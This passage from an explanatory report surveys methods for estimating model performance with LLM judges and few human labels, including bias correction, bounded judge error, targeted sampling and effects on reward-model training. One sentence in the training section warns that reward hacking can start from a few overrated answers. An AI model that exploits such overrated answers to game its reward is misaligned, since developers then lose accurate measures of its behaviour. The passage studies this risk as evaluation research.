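where J is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is 0.1, a one-point mistake in the numerator becomes a ten-point mistake in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for the other's. A comparison in biology that used shared error rates confidently put the better model behind the worse one. Prediction-powered inference avoids this mistake by using separate human labels for each model, which reduces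 the savings when there are many models to compare.

### Accepting a bounded error

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so a developer who accepts a little bias may need fewer labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) jointly estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range. If people mark 20 answers as failures and the judge catches 18 of them, the method assumes that the judge's true detection rate lies between about 78% and 94%. The range narrows as people label more answers.

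This lowered the squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all cases alike. A version that estimates a separate error rate for each level of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions match the effect of adding roughly 10% and 43% more human labels. The reductions were largest when human labels were scarce.

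In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) limit the effect of a judge's bias without using human labels. They measure how much the judge's scores move when only something irrelevant changes, such as formatting. They then compress the scores and add random noise until such a shift is unlikely to exceed a chosen size. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. But the guarantee holds only for the dataset and the kinds of change they tested, and it doesn't make the judge agree with people.

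### Choosing which cases people label

Dorner and colleagues state in a later version of their paper that the limit applies to random samples, so a developer might save more labels by choosing which cases people label. One way is to label a larger share of the cases where the judge is most likely to be wrong. The developer still has to label some of the other cases and weight the results by each group's true size. Suppose a judge errs on 40% of the fifth of cases where its confidence is lowest and on 5% of the rest, or 12% overall. If people labeled only the low-confidence cases, the judge's error rate would appear to be 40%. With the best division, about 36% of the human labels go to the low-confidence fifth, and the developer needs 30% fewer labels than with random sampling to get the same precision.

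Researchers have tried several ways of finding the doubtful cases. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model estimates how likely each AI label is to be wrong, and people review cases sampled according to those probabilities, up to a fixed budget. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that learns to predict errors from the AI's labels and stated confidence. The method also draws 10% of the cases uniformly at random to keep the results stable. This seems sensible, since even GPT-6 was often highly confident in its wrong verdicts.

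*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of using few human labels to measure how well an AI judge agrees with people. The method draws 20 random subsets of a dataset and calculates how well the judge agrees with other AI models on each. It picks the subset where that agreement is closest to the figure for the whole dataset, and people label only those cases. Across 15 datasets, this took 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy, and in one medical example it saved $1,041.67. It works only if the other models' disagreements with the judge resemble people's, so an error that all the models share could go unnoticed.

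### What may carry over to training

The formula for random error probably also applies to training reward models. If a judge reverses preference labels at random, a reward model trained on them learns smaller gaps between scores but, with enough data, still ranks responses in the same order. The judge's biases should also affect the reward model, since reward models learn their labelers' consistent preferences.

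The factor of two doesn't apply directly to training, because it concerns unbiased estimates of an average, and a developer can train a good model without one. Policies trained entirely on AI labels have matched policies trained on quick human comparisons, so in those cases AI labels replaced more than half of the human ones. But the average bias may understate the risk of reward hacking, which can start from a few badly overrated answers.

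Some direct evidence comes from training classifiers, a simpler kind of model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* trained them on either human or AI labels to detect hate speech. Training on all the AI labels gave the best results for three of the four language models used as a starting point, but adding more labels had diminishing returns. A classifier trained on $4 worth of AI labels scored 0.760 out of 1, and $29 worth raised that only to 0.771.

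The study tested four methods for choosing which comments to label, and none reliably beat random selection with either human or AI labels. Preference data may be different, since targeted human labels did help in the RLTHF experiments. This may be because RLTHF, like Skywork-Reward-V2, used human labels to correct AI labels across a much larger dataset, whereas the hate-speech classifiers learned only from the comments selected for them.
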